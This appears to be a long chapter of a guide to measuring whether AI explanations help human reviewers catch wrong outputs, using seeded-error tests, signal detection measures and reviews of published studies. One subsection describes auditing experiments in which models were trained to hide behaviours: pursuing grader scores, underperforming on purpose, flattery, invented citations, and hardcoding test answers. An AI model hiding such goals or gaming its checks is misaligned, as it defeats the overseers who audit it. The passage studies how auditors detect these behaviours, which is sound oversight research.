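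The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, five didn't know how to resolve the disagreements, and two would measure faithfulness, which is the sensible option.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explainers agree about it. This would spare reviewers some confusion, but two explainers can agree and both be wrong, so the team would still have to test faithfulness.

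### What to show the reviewer

The reviewer should first check whether the answer changed between runs. If seven runs produce the answer that the buyer may transfer a contract and three produce the opposite answer, the split matters more than any of the ten explanations, and the case should go to a full check of the source.

When repeated runs give the same answer for different reasons, the display should separate the claims that recur from those that don't. Suppose nine of ten runs cite clause 9 and one cites clause 14. The reviewer should see clause 9 on its page, with a note that one run cited clause 14 and a link to that clause. The rare claim may be invented or may be the exception that decides the case, and the reviewer can find out by reading the clause. The display should not present the count as a confidence score, because a model can give the same false reason in all ten runs.

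For feature scores, a range of ranks is clearer than an average. A reviewer who reads "Debt ranked between first and fourth in 20 runs" can see not to build an argument on its position. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* cautions that a standard deviation alone doesn't establish whether the variation is substantial. The team should therefore decide beforehand which differences would change a reviewer's decision, and flag only those. Some variation is legitimate, since a verifier can return either of two correct minimal explanations.

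Disagreements between explanation methods should go to the engineers, as should explanations of the decision process. *XALIGN* (2026) argues for treating these disagreements as a source of insight into the model, but a reviewer with a queue of contracts would probably pick the more familiar chart.

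## Designing a test of error detection

A reviewer can approve a wrong answer even when the explanation next to it is faithful and stable. To test whether an explanation helps reviewers catch errors, a team has to show two groups of reviewers the same outputs with known errors, give the explanation to only one group, and count the errors each group rejects.

### The procedure

For the law firm in the earlier specification, a test could run as follows:

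1. Choose the comparison. Both groups get the contracts and a search box, and one group also gets the explanation.
2. Collect extracted answers and have experts confirm the correct ones. Write a wrong version of each in the same format and at the same level of detail, then run the explainer on both versions exactly as the pipeline would.
3. Set the share of wrong answers, for example 30%, and draw at random which version of each answer a lawyer sees.
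4. Assign lawyers to the two groups at random, treating junior and senior lawyers separately so that both groups get a similar mix.
5. For each answer, record the verdict, the time taken, the lawyer's confidence, and whether the lawyer opened the explanation and the contract.
6. For each group, calculate the error detection rate and the share of correct answers rejected.

The number of errors should vary between lawyers, because someone who knows that a batch contains three will stop looking after the third. Having each lawyer work both with and without explanations would take fewer people, but a lawyer who learns from the explanations where amendments are easy to miss will use that knowledge when working without them.

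The record of what lawyers opened helps diagnose a bad result. If they rarely opened the explanation, the team should look at the display. If they read it and still accepted the wrong answers, the explanation is more likely to be the problem. Confidence ratings show which missed errors might still be checked again, since an unsure lawyer can ask a colleague.

### The errors behind the averages

Irons and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their wildlife study. They recruited 162 members of the American public online and randomly split them into three groups of 54. One group received the full article, one received the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and one received a language model's explanation. Everyone judged 15 answers, five about each of three articles, and rated their confidence after each one.

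The groups' average accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, with no significant difference. Their acceptance rates were 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%, which did differ significantly. Together, the two averages give an estimate of how many errors each group caught. Let D be the share of wrong answers that a group rejected and K the share of correct answers that it accepted. With 30% of answers wrong:

accuracy = 0.7K + 0.3D

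acceptance = 0.7K + 0.3(1 − D)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes K:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.6D − 0.3

D = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the explanation group, D = 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6 = 0.405. Substituting this into the first equation gives K = 0.981. The same steps for the other groups give the estimates below.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
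|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (D) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (1 − K) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

These are approximations from group means. They assume that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong, but the study set that share only on average and later excluded some responses.

Irons and colleagues' own test on the wrong answers supports the main result. The groups differed greatly (F(2,159) = 37.37, p < .001), with the explanation group 1.18 standard deviations below the article group and 1.78 below the passage group. The estimates put the groups in the same order. The test doesn't establish that passages work better than the full article, so the 7-point gap between the passage group (81%) and the article group (74%) could be chance.

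Overall accuracy hid the problem because most answers were correct. The explanation group caught wrong answers at a rate 33 percentage points lower than the article group, which lowered its overall accuracy by about 10 points. It also accepted correct answers at a rate 7 points higher, which raised its accuracy by 5. The problem would have been even harder to see if fewer answers had been wrong. If only 5% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything is 95% accurate.

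The acceptance rate can mislead in the same way. Irons and colleagues treat about 70% as the appropriate level because 70% of the answers were correct. The article group accepted 71.5%, but only because the number of wrong answers it accepted was close to the number of correct answers it rejected. Someone who accepted 70% of the answers at random would match the benchmark and catch 30% of the errors.

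### Sensitivity and criterion

The explanation group might have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it might have been more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates these possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

Signal detection theory assumes that every answer gives the reviewer an impression, strong or weak, that the answer is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong answers, but some correct answers give a stronger impression than some wrong ones. The reviewer rejects an answer when the strength of the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average strengths for wrong and correct answers. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, measured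 from the midpoint between those averages.

Let H be the share of wrong answers rejected (hits) and F the share of correct answers rejected (false alarms). The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the article group, z(0.737) is 0.63 and z(0.091) is −1.33, so d′ = 1.97 and c = 0.35.

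| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

A higher criterion, c, means that the reviewer needs a stronger impression of error before rejecting. Sensitivity hardly differs between the two groups, but the criterion is far higher in the explanation group. If the explanation group had kept its sensitivity but used the article group's criterion, it would have caught about 71% of the errors. On this estimate, the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept.

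The similarity in sensitivity is less certain than the fall in detection because it depends on the 2% of correct answers that the explanation group rejected, only about 11 judgments. d′ would be about 1.6 if the true share of wrong answers in that group was 28%, and 2.3 if it was 32%, but the detection rate would stay close to 40% in both cases.

A higher criterion doesn't prove that people became careless, either. The results would be the same if the explanations made every answer, right or wrong, look better supported by the same amount. The distinction matters because a warning might help careless reviewers, but an explainer that makes every answer look better supported needs to be replaced.

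The best criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 100 answers at the study's error rate, the article group would miss about 8 errors and wrongly reject 6 correct answers, while the explanation group would miss 18 and wrongly reject 1. In a merger review, a false rejection takes a few minutes of rereading, but a missed error can end up in the client's report, so the explanation group's results would be much worse.

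*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured a similar shift directly. In the study, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people with no AI. The study measured readiness to say yes, which differs slightly from readiness to agree with the AI, because the AI could also recommend "no".

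Papers define a hit in different ways. Berger and colleagues count the acceptance of correct advice as a hit. That definition leaves sensitivity unchanged but flips the sign of the criterion, so a negative value means a tendency to accept. A team should state its definition next to its results.

A team can calculate both measures for each reviewer from its own data. The calculation fails for a reviewer who catches every error or none, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds half a hit to the count and one to the total, so four catches out of four become 4.5/5, or 90%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces a perfect rate with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of errors the reviewer saw, which gives 87.5% for the same reviewer.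 Participants in the wildlife study saw only four or five wrong answers each, so the choice of correction would have affected the results. The choice matters less when each reviewer sees more errors, and fitting one statistical model to all reviewers avoids most of the problem.

### How far the result carries

The wildlife study prompted its explainer to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told participants that the explanation was a different AI's check on whether the answer was correct. The same model, GPT-OSS:20B, had written both the answers and the explanations. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to accept an answer with a confident justification. The 40% is therefore a fair warning about explainers that justify whatever answer they are given. An explainer prompted to look for faults might do better, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

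The published detection result also combines explanations that supported a wrong answer with those that gave reasons against it. The detection rate for wrong answers with convincing supporting explanations could well be below 40%. A new test should report a separate detection rate for each type of explanation.

Participants who were given passages or an explanation also couldn't open the article. The study therefore tested explanations as a replacement for the source, whereas reviewers in most pipelines would have both. Reviewers who can check the article may catch more errors, or they may read the explanation and never open the article. For this reason, both groups in the procedure get the contracts.

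The errors were artificial too, and the researchers edited them to match the correct answers in format and detail. This stopped participants from spotting errors by style alone, but it doesn't make them typical of the model's own errors. Some, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland, are easy to refute with one look at the article.

How many errors people catch depends on the type of error. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of AI help for people reporting illegal online content, found that near misses by the AI hurt people's accuracy more than advice that was too broad or out of scope. The error set should also include omissions as a separate category. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught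 93. The seven that none caught were all deletions of information. Litvak doesn't know how his planted errors compare with those in real papers, and the same uncertainty applies to any test that uses planted errors.

A law firm can reduce this doubt by seeding mistakes that its tool has actually made. If the firm has logged twenty cases in which the tool missed an amendment, it can recreate that mistake in other contracts.

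Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less inclined to accept the explanations because they care more about the result. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people with more relevant knowledge had better sensitivity but the same criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from lay participants solving word puzzles. A team should therefore test the people who will do the job.

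Irons and colleagues excluded articles on which a participant had barely opened the supporting information or had finished in under 30 seconds, and they replaced participants who lost two or more articles. This makes sense in a study of how people use explanations, but a firm also needs to know about the lawyer who stops opening them after the first week. Its main analysis should therefore keep all participants in their assigned groups. Irons and colleagues also timed only the correct judgments. By the estimates above, acceptances made up about 85% of these in the explanation group and 74% in the article group. If accepting is quicker than rejecting, part of the time saved comes from the explanation group's higher share of acceptances.

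### When errors are rare

In a good pipeline, far fewer than 30% of outputs are wrong, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as finding weapons in luggage scans or abnormalities in medical images. When targets became rare, people's criterion shifted strongly towards answering "nothing there", but their sensitivity did not change significantly.

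With the same shift, the wildlife study's article group would catch about half of the errors instead of 74%, assuming its sensitivity stayed at 2.0 and its criterion rose from 0.35 to 1.0. Nobody knows whether the criterion would move that far. Most of the rare-target conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, and reading contracts is a different task from visual search. But a detection rate measured at a 30% error rate probably overstates detection in a pipeline with a 3% error rate.

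With 1% of outputs wrong, reviewers who kept the article group's original criterion would reject about 12 correct outputs for every error they caught. Most people would respond by rejecting fewer outputs, so the shift isn't simply carelessness.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of those images on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If three independent reviewers each catch 40% of errors, as in the wildlife study's explanation group, a majority vote catches only 35%. Holding back any answer that at least one reviewer rejects would catch 78%, but it would also raise more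 false alarms.

Feedback during training also affects the criterion. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people labelled images, 20% of which showed abnormal cells. They missed fewer of the abnormal images when 50% of the separate feedback images were abnormal than when 20% were. A team that trains reviewers before a test should therefore give both groups the same practice cases.

Rare errors make the test itself much larger, because only wrong outputs provide evidence about detection. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, makes the same point about medical tests, where a rarer disease means recruiting more people to measure how often the test finds it. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* sets out a standard formula by Buderer. In the terms used here, to estimate a detection rate D to within ±W with 95% confidence:

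wrong outputs needed = 1.96² × D(1 − D) / W²

total outputs = wrong outputs needed / share of outputs that are wrong

Estimating a detection rate near 70% with a margin of error of 5 points requires 323 wrong outputs. To get that many, a team needs about 1,080 outputs in total if 30% of them are wrong, or about 6,460 if 5% are.

Comparing two groups takes more judgments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%, each group must judge about 290 wrong outputs if all the judgments are independent. But one reviewer's judgments are usually correlated, because a careful reviewer tends to catch many errors and a careless one few. The usual correction multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong outputs per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between one reviewer's judgments. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs to judge about 550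 wrong outputs, which takes 55 reviewers. The table shows the time this would take reviewers at the article group's 45.8 seconds per judgment.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs per reviewer | Time per reviewer | Outputs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33 | 25 minutes | 1,800 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 hour 16 minutes | 5,500 |
| 5% | 200 | 2 hours 33 minutes | 11,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 12 hours 43 minutes | 55,000 |

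A law firm won't find 110 lawyers who can each spare a day and a half. It can compare the two designs at an error rate of 20% or 30%, then run a smaller test at a realistic rate to see how much detection drops. It could also add a few seeded errors to the normal queue over several months, as long as the software reliably removes them before the report goes to the client.

A small team may be able to detect only large effects. The wildlife study had about 240 wrong answers per group, which was plenty to show a drop from 74% to 40%. Confirming the 7-point difference between passages and the full article would have required about 550 wrong answers per group, even before correcting for repeated judgments.

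### Why ratings are no substitute

It would be much cheaper to ask reviewers whether the explanation helped. In the wildlife study, that would have picked the wrong winner.

| Average rating | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the support (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the support (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
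| Confidence in own judgments (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

All three groups judged answers from the same set with the same planned error rate, so the explanation group had no good reason to trust the AI more. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers inferred that the AI was accurate. Asking people how much they trusted the explanations would not have revealed the missed errors, since they trusted the explanations about as much as they trusted the article. Their confidence didn't reveal the missed errors either.

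Across all participants, trust ratings for the AI's answers had a correlation of 0.57 with the number of answers accepted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.425 between a similar rating and agreement with the AI's advice. It also found that people who used the underlying evidence more tended to give lower ratings. A team that tries to maximise trust could therefore discourage people from using the evidence.

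*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that better fits a pipeline's needs: people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Reviewers can't report whether they do this, because they don't know which errors they missed. Ratings are still worth collecting for other purposes, such as measuring effort, because a tool that reviewers find tiring may go unused even if it helps them catch many errors. Participants in the wildlife study rated the full article as more work (11.6 on a scale of 0 to 20) than passages (9.7) or the explanation (9.5).

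## Which explanations help reviewers catch errors

In the wildlife study, people caught far fewer errors with a language model's justification than with the article. Results on other tasks are more mixed. Explanations helped when they quoted the source or laid out the reasoning so that each step was easy to check. Written arguments for an answer saved people time or reading, but did not clearly help them catch wrong answers and sometimes made them miss more of them.

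### Written justifications

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and has been visited by only one spacecraft.

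The researchers split the workers into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages from a search system, while the third instead saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short justification based on those passages. The fourth saw the passages, the verdict and the justification. The fifth saw a "contrastive explanation", two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

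Across all claims, people were right 74% of the time with the justification, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the justification and 2.5 with the passages. But the results were different on the 22% of claims where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong.

| What people saw | Correct where ChatGPT was right | Correct where ChatGPT was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
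|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Verdict and justification | 87% | 35% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Passages, verdict and justification | 87% | 43% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last two columns are estimated from the group averages with the wildlife study's formulas. Every judgment is counted as agreeing or disagreeing with ChatGPT's verdict, even for people who never saw it. As in the wildlife study, the justification seems mainly to have made people more willing to agree, with a smaller effect on how well they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

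Each group made only about 70 judgments on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so the gap between the justification (35%) and no help (49%) is borderline. The gap between the justification and the passages (54%) is more reliable.

The contrastive explanation raised detection from 35% to 56%, but people also rejected more correct verdicts. Sensitivity hardly changed, so seeing both sides mostly made people less inclined to agree with ChatGPT. Let e be the share of verdicts that are wrong. The contrastive explanation produces more correct judgments overall than the one-sided justification only if

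0.21e > 0.14(1 − e)

which means that e must be above 40%. If missing an error costs ten times as much as rejecting a correct answer, the threshold falls to about 6%, which a real pipeline could easily exceed. Even then, the passages are probably the better choice, because people who had them caught about as many errors and rejected fewer correct verdicts.

Contrastive explanations can fail because a language model can argue well for a false claim. For example, when ChatGPT was asked to support the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it wrote that he was third, though he was fifth. Si and colleagues found that people most often chose the side they found more convincing (42% of the reasons they gave). Another 27% were that both texts supported the same answer, since ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side.

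When people who saw only the justification caught a wrong verdict, the most common reason (41%) was that the text contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a Bronx cemetery. The model was GPT-3.5 from mid-2023. Newer models contradict themselves less often, so reviewers may find fewer such clues in the errors that remain.

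### Evidence with and without an explanation

Si and colleagues' combined group had the passages and the justification but caught only 43% of ChatGPT's errors. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that gave everyone the evidence and varied only the explanation. The 208 participants assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Four of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents on the same page. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

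One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which listed the passages that raised or lowered its certainty. The control group got a single sentence repeating the verdict and the score.

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined wrong verdicts | 61% | 68% | 64% |
| Declined correct verdicts | 24% | 29% | 27% |
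| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict (p = 0.16), and each had an estimated sensitivity of about 1.0. People who had an explanation read less of the evidence without any measurable loss, which modestly favors explanations.

The study could have missed a real difference, though. Each group made about 280 judgments on wrong verdicts, roughly the number needed to detect a 10-point change if the judgments were independent, so the 7-point gap between the two kinds of explanation could be real or due to chance. Choosing "do more research" also doesn't show that a reviewer spotted an error, because a cautious person can choose it for every claim.

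The uncertainty explanations may have been too confusing to help. Some participants complained that the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, and the evidence included a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation cited the headline as evidence against the claim, then cited the headline's quotation of the claim as evidence for it.

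All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one evidence document. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. They suggest that placing the evidence inside the task explains the difference, which is plausible but based on a comparison of different studies.

In a trial version of the study by Warren and colleagues, people had to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a time limit and changed the question to draw attention back to the AI's output. In a real pipeline, though, the team may want reviewers to ignore the explanation and read the source.

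*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is a doctoral thesis that reprints this study, so it is not a second experiment. It adds that easy access to the evidence may have masked differences between the explanations. The study's correlation of 0.425 between trust and use of the AI's advice needs checking, because the paper gives a positive correlation for all participants together but a negative one within each of the three groups. These can hardly both be true when the groups used the advice about equally often.

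### Quoted sources, on screen and aloud

An earlier experiment found a clear benefit from explanations, but most of its explanations were quotations. In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), 525 crowdworkers in seven groups accepted or rejected a system's answers to 40 questions people had typed into Google. Half the answers were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for each correct answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of all answers they judged correctly.

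| What people got | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57% | |
| Answer and the system's confidence | 68% | |
| The same, with the source sentence | 76% | 75% |
| The same, with the source paragraph | 70% | 78% |
| The same, with a rewritten sentence | 71% | |

Half the answers were wrong, so an accuracy of 78% means that people rejected at least 55% of the wrong ones, even if they accepted every correct one. Adding only a confidence score to the answer raised accuracy by 11 points, so a test that compares an explanation with no help could show a benefit that the score alone would provide.

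The most useful comparison for anyone building a pipeline is between the source sentence and a version that González and colleagues rewrote by hand, keeping the length the same but adding relevant details from the rest of the paragraph. People judged the answers less accurately with the rewritten sentence than with the original. The researchers conclude that length isn't the only thing that makes a spoken explanation hard to use, and suggest that information density may matter too. The full paragraph worked well on screen but poorly as speech, probably because it took 30 to 40 seconds to hear and listeners can't skim or look back.

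Two design choices make the benefit look larger or more certain than it is. The study had no on-screen group without an explanation, so the on-screen results can only be compared with spoken baselines. The researchers also removed questions where the answer was correct but the quotation didn't support it, so in the remaining questions, a quotation that didn't support the answer always meant the answer was wrong. A real system will sometimes find the right answer but quote the wrong passage, and reviewers who have learned to rely on that clue will reject the correct answer.

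### Layouts that make reasoning easier to follow

When the output is a chain of reasoning, the reviewer needs a way to check each step. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether layout helps by showing solutions to grade-school math problems in four formats with the same content. One was ordinary text. The three interactive formats were highlighted text that appeared a step at a time, lines of pseudo-code, and a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the next. All three also had a summary of the problem and color-coded variables.

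In one problem, the goal is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The width is 60 inches (5 feet) and the length is 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. If a solution converts 60 inches to 6 feet, a reader of the text has to notice the error in the middle of a paragraph, whereas in the diagram the two numbers appear in neighboring boxes.

The 125 students each judged ten solutions in one format, and nine of the ten contained an error. This makes accuracy a poor measure, since a student who rejected everything would score 90%, higher than any of the groups. With D for the detection rate and K for the share of correct solutions accepted, as before,

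accuracy = 0.9D + 0.1K

K must lie between 0 and 1, so D must lie between (accuracy − 0.1) / 0.9 and accuracy / 0.9.

| Format | Accuracy | Possible detection rate | Found the wrong step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 71–82% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Step-by-step text | 80.6% | 78–90% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 81–92% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 84–95% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

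The ranges for ordinary text and the diagram do not overlap, so the diagram group caught more errors in this sample regardless of how it judged the correct solutions. The share of students who found the step with the error is even better evidence, because they can't easily guess which step it is.

Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time. Three different outcomes would not normally give identical results, so at least two of these figures are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons between formats support the gains in accuracy and in finding the faulty step, but not the gain in speed.

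The experiment also can't show which feature helped, because the interactive formats share several features and did not differ significantly in accuracy. A team could start with the simplest format, which is step-by-step text with a summary of the given facts. Diagrams add a risk, because a language model that draws one could correct an error in the reasoning without flagging it, or add a new error. Zhou and colleagues used fixed templates and tagged steps to keep the content the same.

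### Wrong explanations for right answers

Si and colleagues classed an explanation as wrong if its verdict was wrong, regardless of the reasoning, so their experiment can't show what happens when the verdict is right but the explanation is wrong. Suppose an AI system correctly identifies a bird, but its explanation mentions a white wing bar that the bird doesn't have. A careful reviewer who checks the explanation will find the error and may reject a correct answer.

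*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of incorrect explanations in an experiment with 136 participants. Participants first identified birds from photographs alone, then saw the AI's advice with an explanation and could change their answers. Each participant saw both correct and incorrect explanations. Some got explanations in words, and others got photographs of similar birds. Incorrect explanations affected how people relied on the advice and how well the person and the AI did together. The effect of the format depended on cognitive style, meaning whether someone takes in words or images more easily.

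Asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice lets a study distinguish two kinds of harm. People rely on the AI too much when they switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and too little when they keep a wrong answer despite correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues also propose a measure, "deception of reliance", that compares people's reliance under incorrect and correct explanations.

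A seeded-error test for a pipeline should include some correct answers with faulty explanations. Otherwise, reviewers who reject an answer whenever its explanation looks wrong will seem more reliable than they are. The display could also let reviewers record "right answer, wrong reason", which would help the engineers who maintain the explainer.

### Searching a whole model for a planted behaviour

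Auditors have to find out whether a model has a hidden problem at all, rather than judge one answer at a time. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to behave badly in a specific way and to hide it, then ask other people to find the behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), in which three of four teams discovered that a model was secretly pursuing high scores from the system that graded it during training. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming.

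These games show that people can sometimes find a planted behavior, but four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributes, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

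With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. In the best tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the target model's responses to the agent, without examining the target model's internals. When these prompts were plain text for the target model to continue, the success rate rose to 58.0%. Without the helper, text continuation was no better than chat, largely because the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs.

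The effect of interpretability tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that had learned the behavior from written descriptions and had only light training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

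Gains on some individual behaviors were much larger than the averages. The chat-only agent noticed one model's skepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about government and regulation. Another model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. There, the same tool found relevant features, about the input and output of programming problems, but the agent still asked only general questions about coding and never formed the right hypothesis.

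Misleading explanations can also waste an auditor's time. One tool altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The auditing agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behavior that nobody had planted and found no average benefit. The tools changed the predictions of the AI agent using them, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Some outputs revealed a useful association, such as one the model had memorized, while others misled the agent or missed the relevant fact. The researchers also let Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

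These results don't measure how much the tools help a human auditor, who might be better than an agent at ignoring noise or might be more easily distracted. The scoring is also generous to auditors who report many false suspicions. An auditor who reports ten suspicions about a model, nine of them false, gives the engineers a lot of extra work.

### Why the results differ

Three experiments measured whether people rejected an AI system's wrong answers with and without a written explanation. Their results seem to differ on how much harm explanations do, but they differ less when the comparisons are grouped by whether people with the explanation could also read the source.

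| Comparison | Source available with the explanation | Caught without the explanation | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues, wildlife articles | No | 74% | 40% |
| Si and colleagues, justification only | No | 54% | 35% |
| Si and colleagues, justification and passages | Yes | 54% | 43% |
| Warren and colleagues, verdict explanation | Yes | 64% | 61% |
| Warren and colleagues, uncertainty explanation | Yes | 64% | 68% |

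This pattern fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only as far as people can check the answer, but it is inferred mostly by comparing studies with different tasks. Si and colleagues varied access to the source within one experiment. Adding the passages raised detection from 35% to 43%, but the difference was not significant. The ten passages totaled nearly 1,900 words, and people spent under three minutes on each claim, so they must have skimmed. Giving reviewers a source may do little to keep a confident summary from misleading them if the source takes too long to search.

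Experiments that varied how easily people could check the explanation give firmer evidence. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the layout of the reasoning, students found the wrong step more often. González and colleagues replaced a quotation with a rewritten sentence of the same length, and people did worse.

The AI's verdict may also cause some of the harm that researchers attribute to its explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, both groups that saw a justification also saw a verdict, and they had the two highest criteria. No group saw a verdict alone, so the experiment can't separate the verdict's effect from the justification's. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' study saw the verdict, and adding an explanation changed little. Benk and Miller varied whether people saw a recommendation in their word puzzles, and those who saw one needed less evidence to say yes.

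In the wildlife study, all three groups saw the AI's answers, but only the explanation group accepted far too many of them. This may not be a true counterexample, because the instructions presented the explanation as another AI's check, so that group in effect saw a second verdict that nearly always agreed with the first. An experiment could settle the question by giving everyone the source and randomly assigning people to see a verdict, a justification, both or neither.

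The evidence on expertise is weaker because researchers can't assign people a level of expertise. Spitzer and colleagues compared people who knew more about birds with people who knew less, but those groups may also differ in other ways, such as how much they care about the task. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study had all taken maths beyond high school and were checking problems written for children. That may be why most of them caught errors even in ordinary text, but the study had no group with less maths training for comparison.

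Task difficulty also affects the results. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who had only the passages were 79% accurate on the claims ChatGPT got right and 54% accurate on the claims it got wrong. They never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so the 54% reflects harder claims. Missing evidence was part of the reason, because the ten passages contained everything needed for only 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those claims and 67.6% of the rest, and people also did worse on the rest.

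If a team tests reviewers by seeding errors at random among easy documents, the reviewers will catch a larger share of errors than they would in practice, where the AI tends to fail on the cases that are hardest to check. Recreating logged mistakes helps only if the team also recreates the conditions that caused them, such as an amendment that the search software can't find.

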